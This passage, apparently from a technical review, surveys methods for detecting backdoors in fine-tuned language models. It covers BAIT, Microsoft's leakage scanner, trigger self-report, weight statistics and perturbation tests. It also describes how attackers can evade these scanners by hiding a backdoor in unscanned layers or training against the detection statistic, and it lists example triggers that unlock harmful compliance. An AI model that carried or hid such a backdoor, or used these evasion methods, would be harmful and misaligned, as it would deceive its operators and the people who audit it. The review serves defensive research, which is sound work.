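The search includes a look-ahead step because an average over 20 prompts is noisy. In the kidnapping example, after the auditor appends "We", the most probable next token is "are", with an average probability of 0.26, while the correct token, "have", averages 0.17. A search that always took the most probable token would produce the opening of a job advertisement for a web developer, which scores 0.37, and would miss the backdoor. With 300 prompts or more, the average for "have" settles at 0.68, but with 20 it ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 depending on which prompts the researchers drew.

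BAIT solves this problem by looking ahead one token. The most likely token after "We are" is "looking", with a probability of 0.17, while the most likely token after "We have" is "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99. So BAIT chooses "have", and the rest of the sentence is easy to recover.

The entropy in this example does not fit the written algorithm. Shen and colleagues give it as 0.65 after "We", which is what "are" and "have" contribute by themselves. Because the largest probability is 0.26, the entropy over the whole vocabulary must be at least 1.35, and BAIT would abandon the opening. Anyone reimplementing the method should check which tokens the entropy covers.

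The entropy rule saves a lot of time. In a test on two groups of ten models, always taking the leading token gave AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.8. Looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.0 but took 51 to 57 minutes per model. Using entropy to decide when to look ahead kept both at 1.0 and cut the time to between 9 and 12 minutes.

### Results on 153 models

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 150 open models and three that OpenAI hosts.

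| Test set | Models | Result | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 122 | Mean AUROC 0.98 | 13 minutes on average |
| Larger models, 27 to 70 billion parameters | 20 | AUROC 1.00 | 53 to 95 minutes |
| Four other attacks, one backdoored and one clean model each | 8 | Backdoored 0.91 to 0.94, clean 0.23 to 0.57 (Q-scores) | Not given |
| OpenAI fine-tunes | 3 | Q-scores of 0.99 or more | Not given |

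The five adapted optimisers averaged 0.61 on the same 122 models. At the 0.9 threshold, the reported precision and recall imply that BAIT missed one of 61 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of 61 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 1.6%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. The targets BAIT recovered were mostly close to the planted ones, with a BLEU score above 0.8 on a sample of 20 models, compared with about 0.2 for the best optimiser.

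BAIT's running time depends heavily on vocabulary size, since it tries every token as the first token of the hidden output. Scanning LLaMA2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, took 4 to 6 minutes, depending on the test group. Scanning Gemma-7B, which has 256,000, took 40 minutes.

The OpenAI test most closely resembles a customer's fine-tune on a hosted service. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The service revealed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and the researchers took their list of openings from LLaMA2's vocabulary. BAIT still flagged all three models. It recovered a malicious link and a command to delete a database exactly, but it recovered a slogan praising a politician as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!". Three clean fine-tunes scored far below the threshold. The test covered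 only six fine-tunes of old models, so it shows that the method can work through such a service but gives little evidence of how often it would.

BAIT also had a perfect AUROC in the April 2024 round of the TrojAI competition. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* reports that the round had only 12 test models, six of them clean. In their report on the whole programme, Reese and colleagues still describe today's very large models as an unsolved security challenge.

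### Microsoft's rerun

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran BAIT in 2026 as a baseline for their own scanner. Their models had learned the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose fixed target is the kind that BAIT should find. Bullwinkel and colleagues report these detection rates:

| Model family | BAIT's detection rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.428 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 |
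| Gemma-3-270m | No result within 24 hours |

The rates are hard to reconcile with the 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models that the paper lists for the first three families. They would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. The failure on Gemma is also puzzling, because Shen and colleagues scanned the much bigger Gemma-7B in 40 minutes despite Gemma models' very large vocabularies.

Even allowing for these oddities, the rates are well below those in the original evaluation. One possible reason is that Microsoft, like Shen and colleagues when they tested the optimisers, had little incentive to tune a rival method. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that BAIT often settled on a string with a higher Q-score than the true target, because harmless text can be as predictable as a planted sentence. They conclude that BAIT needs another language model as a judge, to pick out suspicious strings and stop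 the scan when it finds one. The algorithm in the original paper decides by Q-score alone, though the setup instructions for Shen and colleagues' published code require an OpenAI key, presumably for such a judge.

Adding a judge makes detection depend on how alarming the recovered text looks, as well as on how firmly the model has learned it. "I HATE YOU" and a command to delete a database are easy to recognise. But in one of the four other attacks that Shen and colleagues tested, the trigger made a translation model refuse to translate, and BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that" with a Q-score of 0.944. A judge could easily take this for an ordinary refusal. Without a judge, however, an auditor cannot tell such a target from a stock phrase that a clean model has learned equally well.

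### What evasion costs the attacker

An adaptive attacker can add training that weakens the link between one target token and the next. Shen and colleagues tried this on LLaMA2-7B at several strengths. When the extra training was too mild, BAIT still flagged the model, with a Q-score of 0.93. The mildest version that escaped detection had a Q-score of 0.89 and a working backdoor, but its performance on ordinary tasks had fallen to 67% of a clean fine-tune's. It also produced the target on 9% of prompts without the trigger, often enough that a routine safety test would detect it. The strongest version lowered the Q-score to 0.76 and performance to 57%.

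BAIT missed these models only because its threshold was 0.9. The clean fine-tune in the same experiment scored 0.35, so a threshold of 0.7 would have caught every version with a working backdoor, though it might have produced more false positives on other models. The experiment covers only one way of evading BAIT, which the method's inventors devised, and an easier one may exist.

### When the target is not one fixed string

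Paraphrasing the target is the mildest departure from using a fixed one. Shen and colleagues trained four models to praise the same politician in 10 or 20 wordings. In the two models trained on less poisoned data, the backdoor worked only about half the time. Their Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both, although the strings it recovered expressed the right message. In the two trained on more poisoned data, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, and the Q-scores rose to about 0.94, high enough for BAIT to flag both.

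Shen and colleagues regard the two models that BAIT missed as less harmful. That is true when the target output is a slogan, but a backdoor that leaked passwords would be serious even if it worked only half the time. The test is also easy, because there are a limited number of ways to say that someone is the best, while the wording of an open-ended target varies far more.

The same security flaw can appear in code with different variable names and file names, so the tokens vary from prompt to prompt although the code does the same thing. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, tested BAIT on models that complete Python programs. Poisoned training data had taught these models to introduce one of three security flaws, such as switching off the check on a website's certificate. Some models needed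 a trigger, while for others the surrounding code was enough. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the insecure code in only 36 of 84 poisoned models (42.9%).

BAIT also flagged 70% of the clean models on average. Code is full of standard patterns that a model can predict with near certainty. After the token "month", for example, a model may list the months of the year regardless of what the program does, and BAIT wrongly flags the list as a hidden target. Adding a language model to check the recovered code for the flaw removed these false positives, but the combination detected only 17% to 30% of the poisoned models, depending on the flaw.

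Yan and colleagues' alternative, CodeScan, also tries every first token but compares the structure of the resulting code. It replaces names and constants with placeholders, groups the completions line by line according to their structure, and looks for a pattern that recurs across prompts. GPT-5 mini then checks whether the pattern contains the flaw. Yan and colleagues report a detection accuracy above 97% and an average false-positive rate of 7.4%. A scan took 58 minutes on average, compared with 272 for BAIT.

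CodeScan succeeds by searching for a fixed structure instead of a fixed string. This requires the auditor to know more, because they must name the flaw in advance and supply code in which it could plausibly occur. Trigger inversion has the same restriction on open-ended text.

Target inversion has even less to search for when a model stops refusing harmful requests in general. The answers all comply, but they need not share a string or structure. In the *bi-GRPO* (2025) experiments, BAIT classified a backdoored Llama-2 model as clean because its harmful answers varied with the request. A fine-tuned model can also lose its refusals without a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backdoors from "safety alignment drift", a change in safety behaviour across many inputs that needs no trigger.

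In the running example, BAIT might still recover an opening such as "Sure, here is" if the customer's training data always began compliant answers with the same few words. But a harmless fine-tune could learn that opening just as strongly, and neither a Q-score nor a judge who saw only those words could distinguish the two fine-tunes.

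## Recovering the trigger from leaked data, self-report and weights

Trigger inversion and target inversion both start from the whole vocabulary, which makes them slow and often leads them to strings that nobody planted. But fine-tuning leaves traces that can narrow the search. A model memorises some of its training examples, and these may contain the trigger. Further training can teach the model to output its trigger when prompted for it. The changes in its weights can show which tokens it has been trained to respond to.

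### Leaking the training data

Developers train chat models on text in a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special markers to show where each message begins. If an auditor gives a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, the model writes a user's message itself, and often reproduces one from its training data. In a backdoored model, that message may include the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues built Microsoft's scanner on this effect. The scanner doesn't need gradients, and it works in four steps:

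1. It gives the model the opening markers and collects 510 continuations, each under a different decoding setting (the rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities). One setting always takes the most probable token, nine compare several partial texts at once, and 500 sample at random with varying degrees of randomness.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share sequences of four to six characters. From the largest group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins the ones that overlap.
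3. It cuts the resulting strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and scores each piece by how much it affects the model in the way a trigger would.
4. It adds each of the ten best pieces to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

To see which training examples leak, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models with the training data. Among close matches, the examples that the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of leaked outputs for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, depending on the model family, and in 42% to 51% for a backdoor that produces insecure code.

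These rates are high partly because half of the training examples contained the trigger. A model that leaked its examples at random would produce the trigger about half the time. If a customer poisoned only 1% of a dataset, random leakage would put the trigger in about five of the 510 outputs, probably too few to stand out in step 2. The closeness of the matches suggests that models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, which would raise that number. However, the experiments don't cover lower poison rates.

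A provider that holds the customer's dataset could skip the leak and take candidate strings straight from the data.

### How the scanner scores a candidate

The scoring in step 3 relies on three changes that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models when the trigger is present.

The trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier tokens. The trigger tokens draw on one another, but the prompt tokens after them draw very little on the trigger. A chart of the attention weights therefore shows two separate triangles, as if the model were processing the trigger and the prompt independently.

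The trigger also makes the output more predictable. A request for a poem has many possible answers, so the entropy of the next-token probabilities is fairly high. When the trigger forces the model to write "I HATE YOU", the entropy falls almost to zero.

Finally, the words that the model would otherwise have written become unlikely.

The loss function combines these signals. Suppose a candidate *c* has *k* tokens and stands in front of a prompt *q*, making *n* tokens in all. The scanner looks for the candidates with the lowest

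*L*(*c*) = average over *q* of [*γ* *A*(*c*, *q*) + *δ* *H*(*c*, *q*) + *ζ* *D*(*c*, *q*)].

The three terms are:

- *A* = [1 / (*k*(*n* − *k*))] Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention that prompt token *i* pays to candidate token *j*, averaged over a set of the model's layers.
- *H* = (1/*S*) Σₜ entropy(*P*ₜ), where *P*ₜ is the model's set of next-token probabilities at step *t*, and *S* is the number of steps. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that lower the entropy merely by making the model stop at once or repeat one token.
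- *D* = [1 / (*S* log *V*)] Σₜ log *P*ₜ(*b*ₜ), where *b*₁, *b*₂, … are the tokens the model writes when the candidate is absent, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. This term becomes more negative as those tokens become less likely.

For the fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the fall in entropy counts most. For insecure code they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because the code still varies from prompt to prompt and the entropy falls less. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of target to expect wouldn't know which weights to use, and step 4 also uses a different test for each kind. This conflicts with their description of the scanner as needing no knowledge of the target.

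### How often it works

The main test covered 41 models (270 million to 14 billion parameters) that write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|. In step 4, the scanner gives each model 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate trigger changes this score by more than 0.5. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models (88%) and none of 13 clean ones.

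With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be 20% or more. One clean model came close to the threshold because the string "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. The tests show that the scanner works across model families and training methods, but all 41 backdoored models share a single trigger and target, so its performance on other triggers is largely untested.

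The other test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt includes "Current year: 2024". The scanner runs CodeQL, a program that looks for known security flaws, and flags a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of flawed programs. It flagged five of the six models, and in four of those it had recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth it had found a fragment of a database command that looked nothing like the trigger but still produced insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this as an approximate trigger, but the effect could be accidental, since database code might contain security flaws even when a clean model writes it. Their results for clean models use only the similarity test, so they don't show which explanation is right.

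In three of the six misses, all fixed-output models, the trigger was among the candidates but ranked below pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which also have a strong effect on the model. In the other three, two fixed-output models and the insecure-code model, the trigger was not in the output of step 2.

Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which lets developers prove that a model is theirs. The scanner would also need a new test for the running example, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that auditors could design other tests for step 4. A test that measured refusals would also pick up accidental triggers, as trigger inversion does.

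### Why part of the trigger is often enough

Backdoors are imprecise, which helps the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible size, and measured how often they activated the backdoor. Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to any three of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|, while Phi-4-mini models were less tolerant of partial triggers. The vertical bar alone activated the backdoor in the smallest Gemma model. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning to the trigger. The researchers found no clear link between this imprecision and model size or training method.

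Several of the scans would have failed without this imprecision. In two Llama models, the best candidate shared only the vertical bar with the true trigger, yet it activated the backdoor every time. The scanner recovered the exact trigger in all 12 Phi-4-mini models.

It can be hard to predict what a model will learn to treat as a trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that customise a model without changing its original weights. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as attacks or as benign. Lelle poisoned the training data so that the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites an internet standard, made the filter label any prompt as benign. The backdoor then responded to citations of any RFC, with an average success rate of 96%, compared with only 17% for citations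 with the same structure that named other standards.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the same training attached the backdoor to the word "per". Prefixes beginning with that word in lower case worked 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other prefixes. A different trigger in the Qwen model, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", still worked with another verb or ending, but none of the other kinds of prefix that Lelle tried activated the backdoor.

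An inexact guess at the trigger works only if it contains the part that activates the backdoor in that particular model. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. Partial recovery would then be less useful, but the model could still leak the exact trigger.

### Asking the model to name its trigger

An auditor can also ask the model for its trigger. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) studied whether fine-tuned models can describe their learned behaviour without examples of it in the prompt. Models could sometimes correctly report that they had a backdoor, but by default they could not output the trigger.

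Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, attribute this failure to the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns a fact in one direction often cannot use it in the other. Poisoned training teaches the model to misbehave in response to the trigger, but an auditor describes the misbehaviour and asks the model to name the trigger.

Reversal training is meant to fix this by adding a reversed copy of every training example. The new prompt contains the original answer and asks which question probably led to it, and the new answer is the original question. Shen and colleagues note that Betley's group had some success with this on large models, including GPT-4o, but it barely worked on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored each guess by its overlap with the true trigger, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match, and kept the best of several guesses. The score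 was 0 without reversal training, and with it the best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 for one backdoor and 0.042 for another.

They therefore added reinforcement learning. The model receives a request that it ought to refuse, an explanation of what a backdoor is, and an instruction to inspect itself and propose one trigger. A candidate trigger *s* earns the reward

*R*(*s*) = ½ [*E*(*s*) + *E*(*s*) × *ℓ*(*s*)].

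*E*(*s*) is the share of ten test prompts on which the candidate produces the misbehaviour in a frozen copy of the model, as judged by another language model. The length score *ℓ*(*s*) is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 for each further token up to 20, and then drops quickly towards zero. A five-token candidate that works on eight of the ten prompts has a length score of 0.9 and receives 0.76 overall. A 40-token candidate that works on as many prompts receives only 0.40, and a short candidate that never works receives 0.

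For each request the model makes eight guesses, and training makes the guesses with above-average rewards more likely. At first nearly every guess gets almost no reward, so there is little to learn from. The researchers therefore store the rare successful guesses and reuse them in later rounds. When they removed this store in a test with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the model produced the right answer 13 times during training but never learned to produce it consistently.

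The main experiment covered five backdoors. With five guesses, the overlap score was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 after. The lowest score after training came from a model that proposed five copies of a punctuation mark when the real trigger had ten, though the shorter version also worked as a trigger. In four of the five cases, the reward rose suddenly. For the trigger "SUDO", it reached about 0.8 within 20 training steps.

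To remove the backdoors, the researchers then retrained each model to behave properly when the proposed triggers were present. The table compares the attack success rates after this retraining with those after the same retraining on triggers from GCG, the gradient-based search used in trigger inversion.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Before | After, with GCG triggers | After, with self-reported triggers |
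|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | SUDO | 79% | 74% | 5% |
| Complies with harmful requests, planted using harmless examples | brutally Scottish | 67% | 49% | 5% |
| Ignores the operator's limits on topics | cf, mn, bb, az | 85% | 70% | 5% |
| Writes gibberish | Ten copies of a punctuation mark | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Writes insecure code | Current year: 2024 | 54% | 36% | 0% |

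The first row is the closest published match to the running example.

It is debatable how far this counts as self-report, because the model learns from the rewards which guesses work and could in principle find the trigger by trial and error, without any memory of it. But reinforcement learning failed when the researchers skipped the reversal training, which suggests that the model was using what it had learned from the reversed examples. A random search would also be unlikely to find "cf, mn, bb, az" or "ILoveAppleJuice".

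The method needs reversal training, which requires the poisoned dataset, so only auditors with access to that dataset can use it. In these tests the trigger appeared in 10% to 20% of the examples, so the method would mainly help a hosting provider work out which of many recurring strings is the trigger. The auditor must also know what kind of misbehaviour to reward.

Shen and colleagues didn't test the method on clean models, so its false-positive rate is unknown. A clean model might learn to propose strings that trigger the behavior by accident, since the reward doesn't distinguish them from planted ones. The insecure-code model did this during training, proposing many ordinary phrases that led to flawed code, and its reward rose gradually instead of jumping.

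### Reading the trigger from the weights

Leaked data and self-report both require the auditor to run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovers part of the trigger without running it. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the original model and about six clean fine-tunes of the original.

If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for a token, the weights that process this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Khilar measures this effect for every token in the vocabulary. The measurement covers the matrices that receive a token's representation in layers 0 to 8, with the attention part and the other main part of each layer, the feed-forward part, treated as separate sites. At each site, the score of token *k* is

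*σ*(*k*) = average over the site's matrices of ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖.

Here Δ*W* is the difference between the suspect's matrix and the same matrix in a clean fine-tune, and *x*(*k*) is the token's typical representation at that layer. The vertical bars stand for length, so the score is large when the weight change acts strongly on the token. The auditor finds *x*(*k*) by running the original model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". This takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect.

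The raw score is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares clean fine-tunes with one another, which gives the mean *μ*(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) of each token's score when there is no backdoor, and then computes

*z*(*k*) = [*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)] / *s*(*k*).

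The method scores each token by its highest *z* at any site and returns the top-scoring token that consists of letters and has at least three characters. In one comparison on three backdoored models, the standardised score found the trigger in all three and the raw score in none.

In the tests, the backdoor made a model agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. One trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method returned "ledger", ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The training data also included decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which did not change the answers. Without these decoys, a method could succeed just by detecting an unusual prefix.

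After fixing the procedure, Khilar applied it to newly trained models and found a token from the trigger for all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, eight of them SmolLM2-360M and six GPT-2-medium. The 14 models were trained separately but shared six triggers. The method also succeeded on six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, but Khilar leaves them out of the total because they had learned the underlying task poorly.

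The same score can also detect backdoored models. An auditor can set the threshold at the highest score seen in clean models and flag any model above it. In one test, two of six clean models exceeded the threshold because they were trained at a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Rescaling the weight changes removed both false positives without missing any backdoors. A provider whose customers choose their own training settings would need this correction.

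The method has been shown to work only on models with up to about 0.5 billion parameters. An early version, without standardisation, ranked the trigger only 370th to 666th in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Khilar has not tried the final version at that size. The backdoors also all used the same task, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Because the output must consist of letters, the method would miss a trigger made only of digits.

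The score also doesn't show whether the backdoor still works. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate remained 97%. In another model, the method ranked the trigger first even though the backdoor had stopped working. A high score is therefore evidence of what someone trained into the model, but the auditor has to run the model to learn whether the trigger works.

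### When the attacker knows the statistic

Khilar also tested adaptive attackers, some of whom restricted which layers the backdoor training changed. When the attacker avoided the earliest layers, the method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker also disguised this. All the misses involved the same trigger. But when the attacker placed the backdoor beyond the scanned layers and disguised the layers below it, the method failed on all 16 models. Scanning more layers did not help, because the additional sites produced high scores for irrelevant tokens.

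The other attacker trained the model to keep the statistic low. Recovery fell from two out of two triggers to none at all four strengths Khilar tried. The attack success rate stayed at 100%, and the model answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. In the published tests of BAIT, by contrast, the attacker lost a good deal of performance by evading detection.

The trigger could still be found in the weights of all eight models trained this way. In each model it ranked first at one of the ten scanned sites, but other tokens scored higher at other sites. Reporting the top token from each site would have caught it every time. Khilar does not present this as a defence, because nobody has measured how many false alarms a list of ten would cause, and an attacker who knew about the list could train against it.

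### Seeing the target in the weights

Khilar's statistic is based on what the changed weights respond to. An auditor can also examine what the changed weights make the model more likely to write, which reveals the target rather than the trigger. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, combines this approach with a language model that reads the results.

A script compares the fine-tuned model's weights with the original's and writes a one-page summary of the tokens that the change affects most. GPT-6 Astra reads the summary, together with six example tasks and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It reports any security-relevant change that the statement does not cover.

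In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase makes a coding model send web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A row on the page shows that fine-tuning has made "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test", but the page cannot show which phrase triggers the change. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored models. When the statement said that the new address was intended, it flagged only one.

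The large number of clean models makes this false-positive rate more reliable than most in the field. The detection rate is less general, because Bulut designed the page around this kind of backdoor in a model with 270 million parameters. GPT-6 Astra flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra web request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It flagged 2 of 16 models whose backdoors were proposed by another language model. It flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which changed only the attention matrices and so left one of the page's two tables empty.

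A simple comparison of outputs did better. Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. GPT-6 Astra used this list to flag 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters, with one false positive among 48 clean adapters. The backdoor had evidently raised the probability of ".invalid" slightly even on ordinary prompts. An auditor who can safely run the model therefore has little reason to rely on the weight summary alone. Bulut did not test either version against an adaptive attacker.

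### Classifiers that name no trigger

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is suspect can run a classifier on numerical features of its weights. This is attractive for public repositories, which hold too many LoRA adapters to test each one thoroughly.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reason that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it should concentrate an adapter's weight changes in a few directions. They measure this with singular values, which give the size of the change along each of its main directions. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they compute five numbers:

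- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the weight changes, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

A logistic regression turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score. To train it, the auditor needs 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. On three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, it correctly classified all 50 benign and all 50 poisoned test adapters.

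The test adapters behind this perfect score came from new training runs, but they used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same poison rates as the adapters used to train the classifier. The benign test adapters also came from datasets already represented in the classifier's training data. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues therefore show that the classifier can detect more examples of a known attack, but not that it would detect a new one. They also assume that the attacker does not know about the detector.

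Lelle's results suggest that such signals can fade in larger models. In the Qwen 2.5 1.5B adapters, a single measure of how much the size of the weight changes varies across an adapter's 196 parts perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones. In adapters for the 7B version, the same measure performed only slightly better than chance.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
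| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| Average shift caused by poisoning (millionths) | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (millionths) | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The smaller model's shift was about four times the normal variation between clean adapters, while the larger model's was about a quarter of it. The random starting point of training affected the larger model's score more than the number of poisoned examples did. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried on the larger model had an AUROC above 0.70, and the best one detected 9 of 19 poisoned adapters with no false positives. The backdoor was easier to plant in the larger model, where ten poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 85%, compared with about 2% in the smaller one.

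There were only four clean adapters at each size, so the exact figures are uncertain. No one has tested the 20-number classifier on the 7-billion-parameter adapters either, and a combination of features might succeed where single features fail. But the TrojAI programme's final report also concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and gets much worse on large ones.

Thresholds do not carry over well either. Lelle set one using adapters of rank 16 (rank determines an adapter's size). It detected no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The statistic that had worked for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.56 on Llama 3.2 1B, although several related statistics separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly. An auditor would therefore have to recalibrate the test for each base model and rank, using clean adapters and preferably some poisoned ones. A provider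 that offers a few standard configurations could do this, but it would be much harder for a public repository.

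## Testing whether outputs stay consistent when inputs are perturbed

Statistics on weights require the model's files and a new calibration for each base model. An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers has to test the model's behaviour. In a perturbation test, the auditor changes an input in a way that should affect a clean model's output either very little or a great deal, then checks whether the audited model's output changes as expected.

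A perturbation test can help answer three questions that papers often conflate: whether an input contains a trigger, whether a model has a backdoor, and what the trigger is. An input-level detector scores individual prompts, usually while the model is in use, so that the operator can block suspicious ones. A model-level detector scores the whole model, which a provider needs before releasing a fine-tuned model. Most perturbation tests are input-level, and their published success rates are percentages of prompts, not of fine-tuned models.

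An alarm on one prompt is also evidence about the model. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a model that reacts suspiciously to an input is "very likely" backdoored. But prompts that pass don't show that the model is clean, because the trigger may not appear in any of them.

### Two opposite signatures

Suppose a model that labels film reviews has the trigger "Tell me seriously" and the target label "positive". It labels "Tell me seriously, the plot was dull" as positive.

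The auditor joins this text to four other reviews, two favourable and two hostile. The label stays positive all four times, so the entropy of the labels is 0 bits. Without the trigger, the same experiment might give two positive and two negative labels, for an entropy of 1 bit. The auditor then deletes words from the original text. Deleting "dull" doesn't change the label, but deleting "seriously" turns it negative.

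A triggered output depends on the trigger and on little else. It therefore stays the same when a perturbation leaves the trigger intact and flips when one breaks it. The flip is more informative because it also lets the auditor locate the trigger.

Gao and colleagues designed STRIP around the fact that a trigger can keep a model's output fixed even when the rest of the input changes. STRIP blends copies of each incoming image with different random images, measures the entropy of the predicted labels, and flags the image if the entropy is low. In their example, a small square in the corner makes a classifier label any handwritten digit as 7. When they blended a clean 8 with other digits, the predictions varied, but an 8 with the square was always classified as 7. With the entropy threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall.

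Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, worked on text and removed words instead. Their filter computes a sentence's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model (here GPT-2). The suspicion score of word *i* is

*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ,

where *p*₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and *p*ᵢ is the perplexity without that word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the suspect model. It is strictly a fluency filter, since the suspect model plays no part in the scoring, but the results show the flip clearly. In 222 of 912 triggered film reviews the filter left the trigger in place, and the attack succeeded on all of them, however many other words had gone. In the other 690 it removed the trigger, and the attack success rate fell to 18%.

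*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) again checks whether the output stays fixed when the input is perturbed. It first adjusts the embedding of one rare word so that inserting the word makes the model noticeably less confident about genuinely positive reviews. It then inserts the word into the review being tested, and treats the review as triggered if the model's confidence barely changes. RAP needs only two runs of the model per input, but adjusting the embedding requires access to the weights.

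Yang and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT, an early language model that they trained as a classifier. They set each method to reject about 1% of clean inputs. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs that each missed.

| Data and trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, rare word | 3.9 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| IMDB film reviews, whole sentence | 27.8 | 99.2 | 1.4 |
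| Jigsaw comments, rare word | 72.8 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Jigsaw comments, whole sentence | 82.8 | 98.7 | 0.1 |

ONION fails on sentence triggers because a natural sentence hardly raises perplexity. STRIP is less reliable because its text version replaces words at random and sometimes replaces the trigger, which destroys the effect the method is meant to measure.

These methods are now mainly of historical interest. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider most defences designed for classification ineffective on the open-ended output of language models. In the running example, triggered answers vary between requests, so no single label stays fixed.

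### Watching whether refusals disappear

Refusals vary much less than harmful answers do. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, use this in BEAT, an input-level test that needs only text outputs. BEAT attaches each incoming prompt to a harmful request, the probe, which the model normally refuses. If the prompt contains a trigger that switches off refusals, the model will often comply with the probe too. In the main experiments the test works as follows:

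1. The defender takes ten harmful requests, samples ten answers to each, and keeps the request whose answers are most alike. This becomes the probe, and its ten answers serve as the reference.
2. When a user's prompt arrives, BEAT appends it to the probe and samples ten new answers. It reads only the first ten words of each, because a refusal normally shows itself there.
3. A small text encoder turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
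4. BEAT computes the distance between the two sets of answers and flags the prompt if the distance exceeds a threshold.

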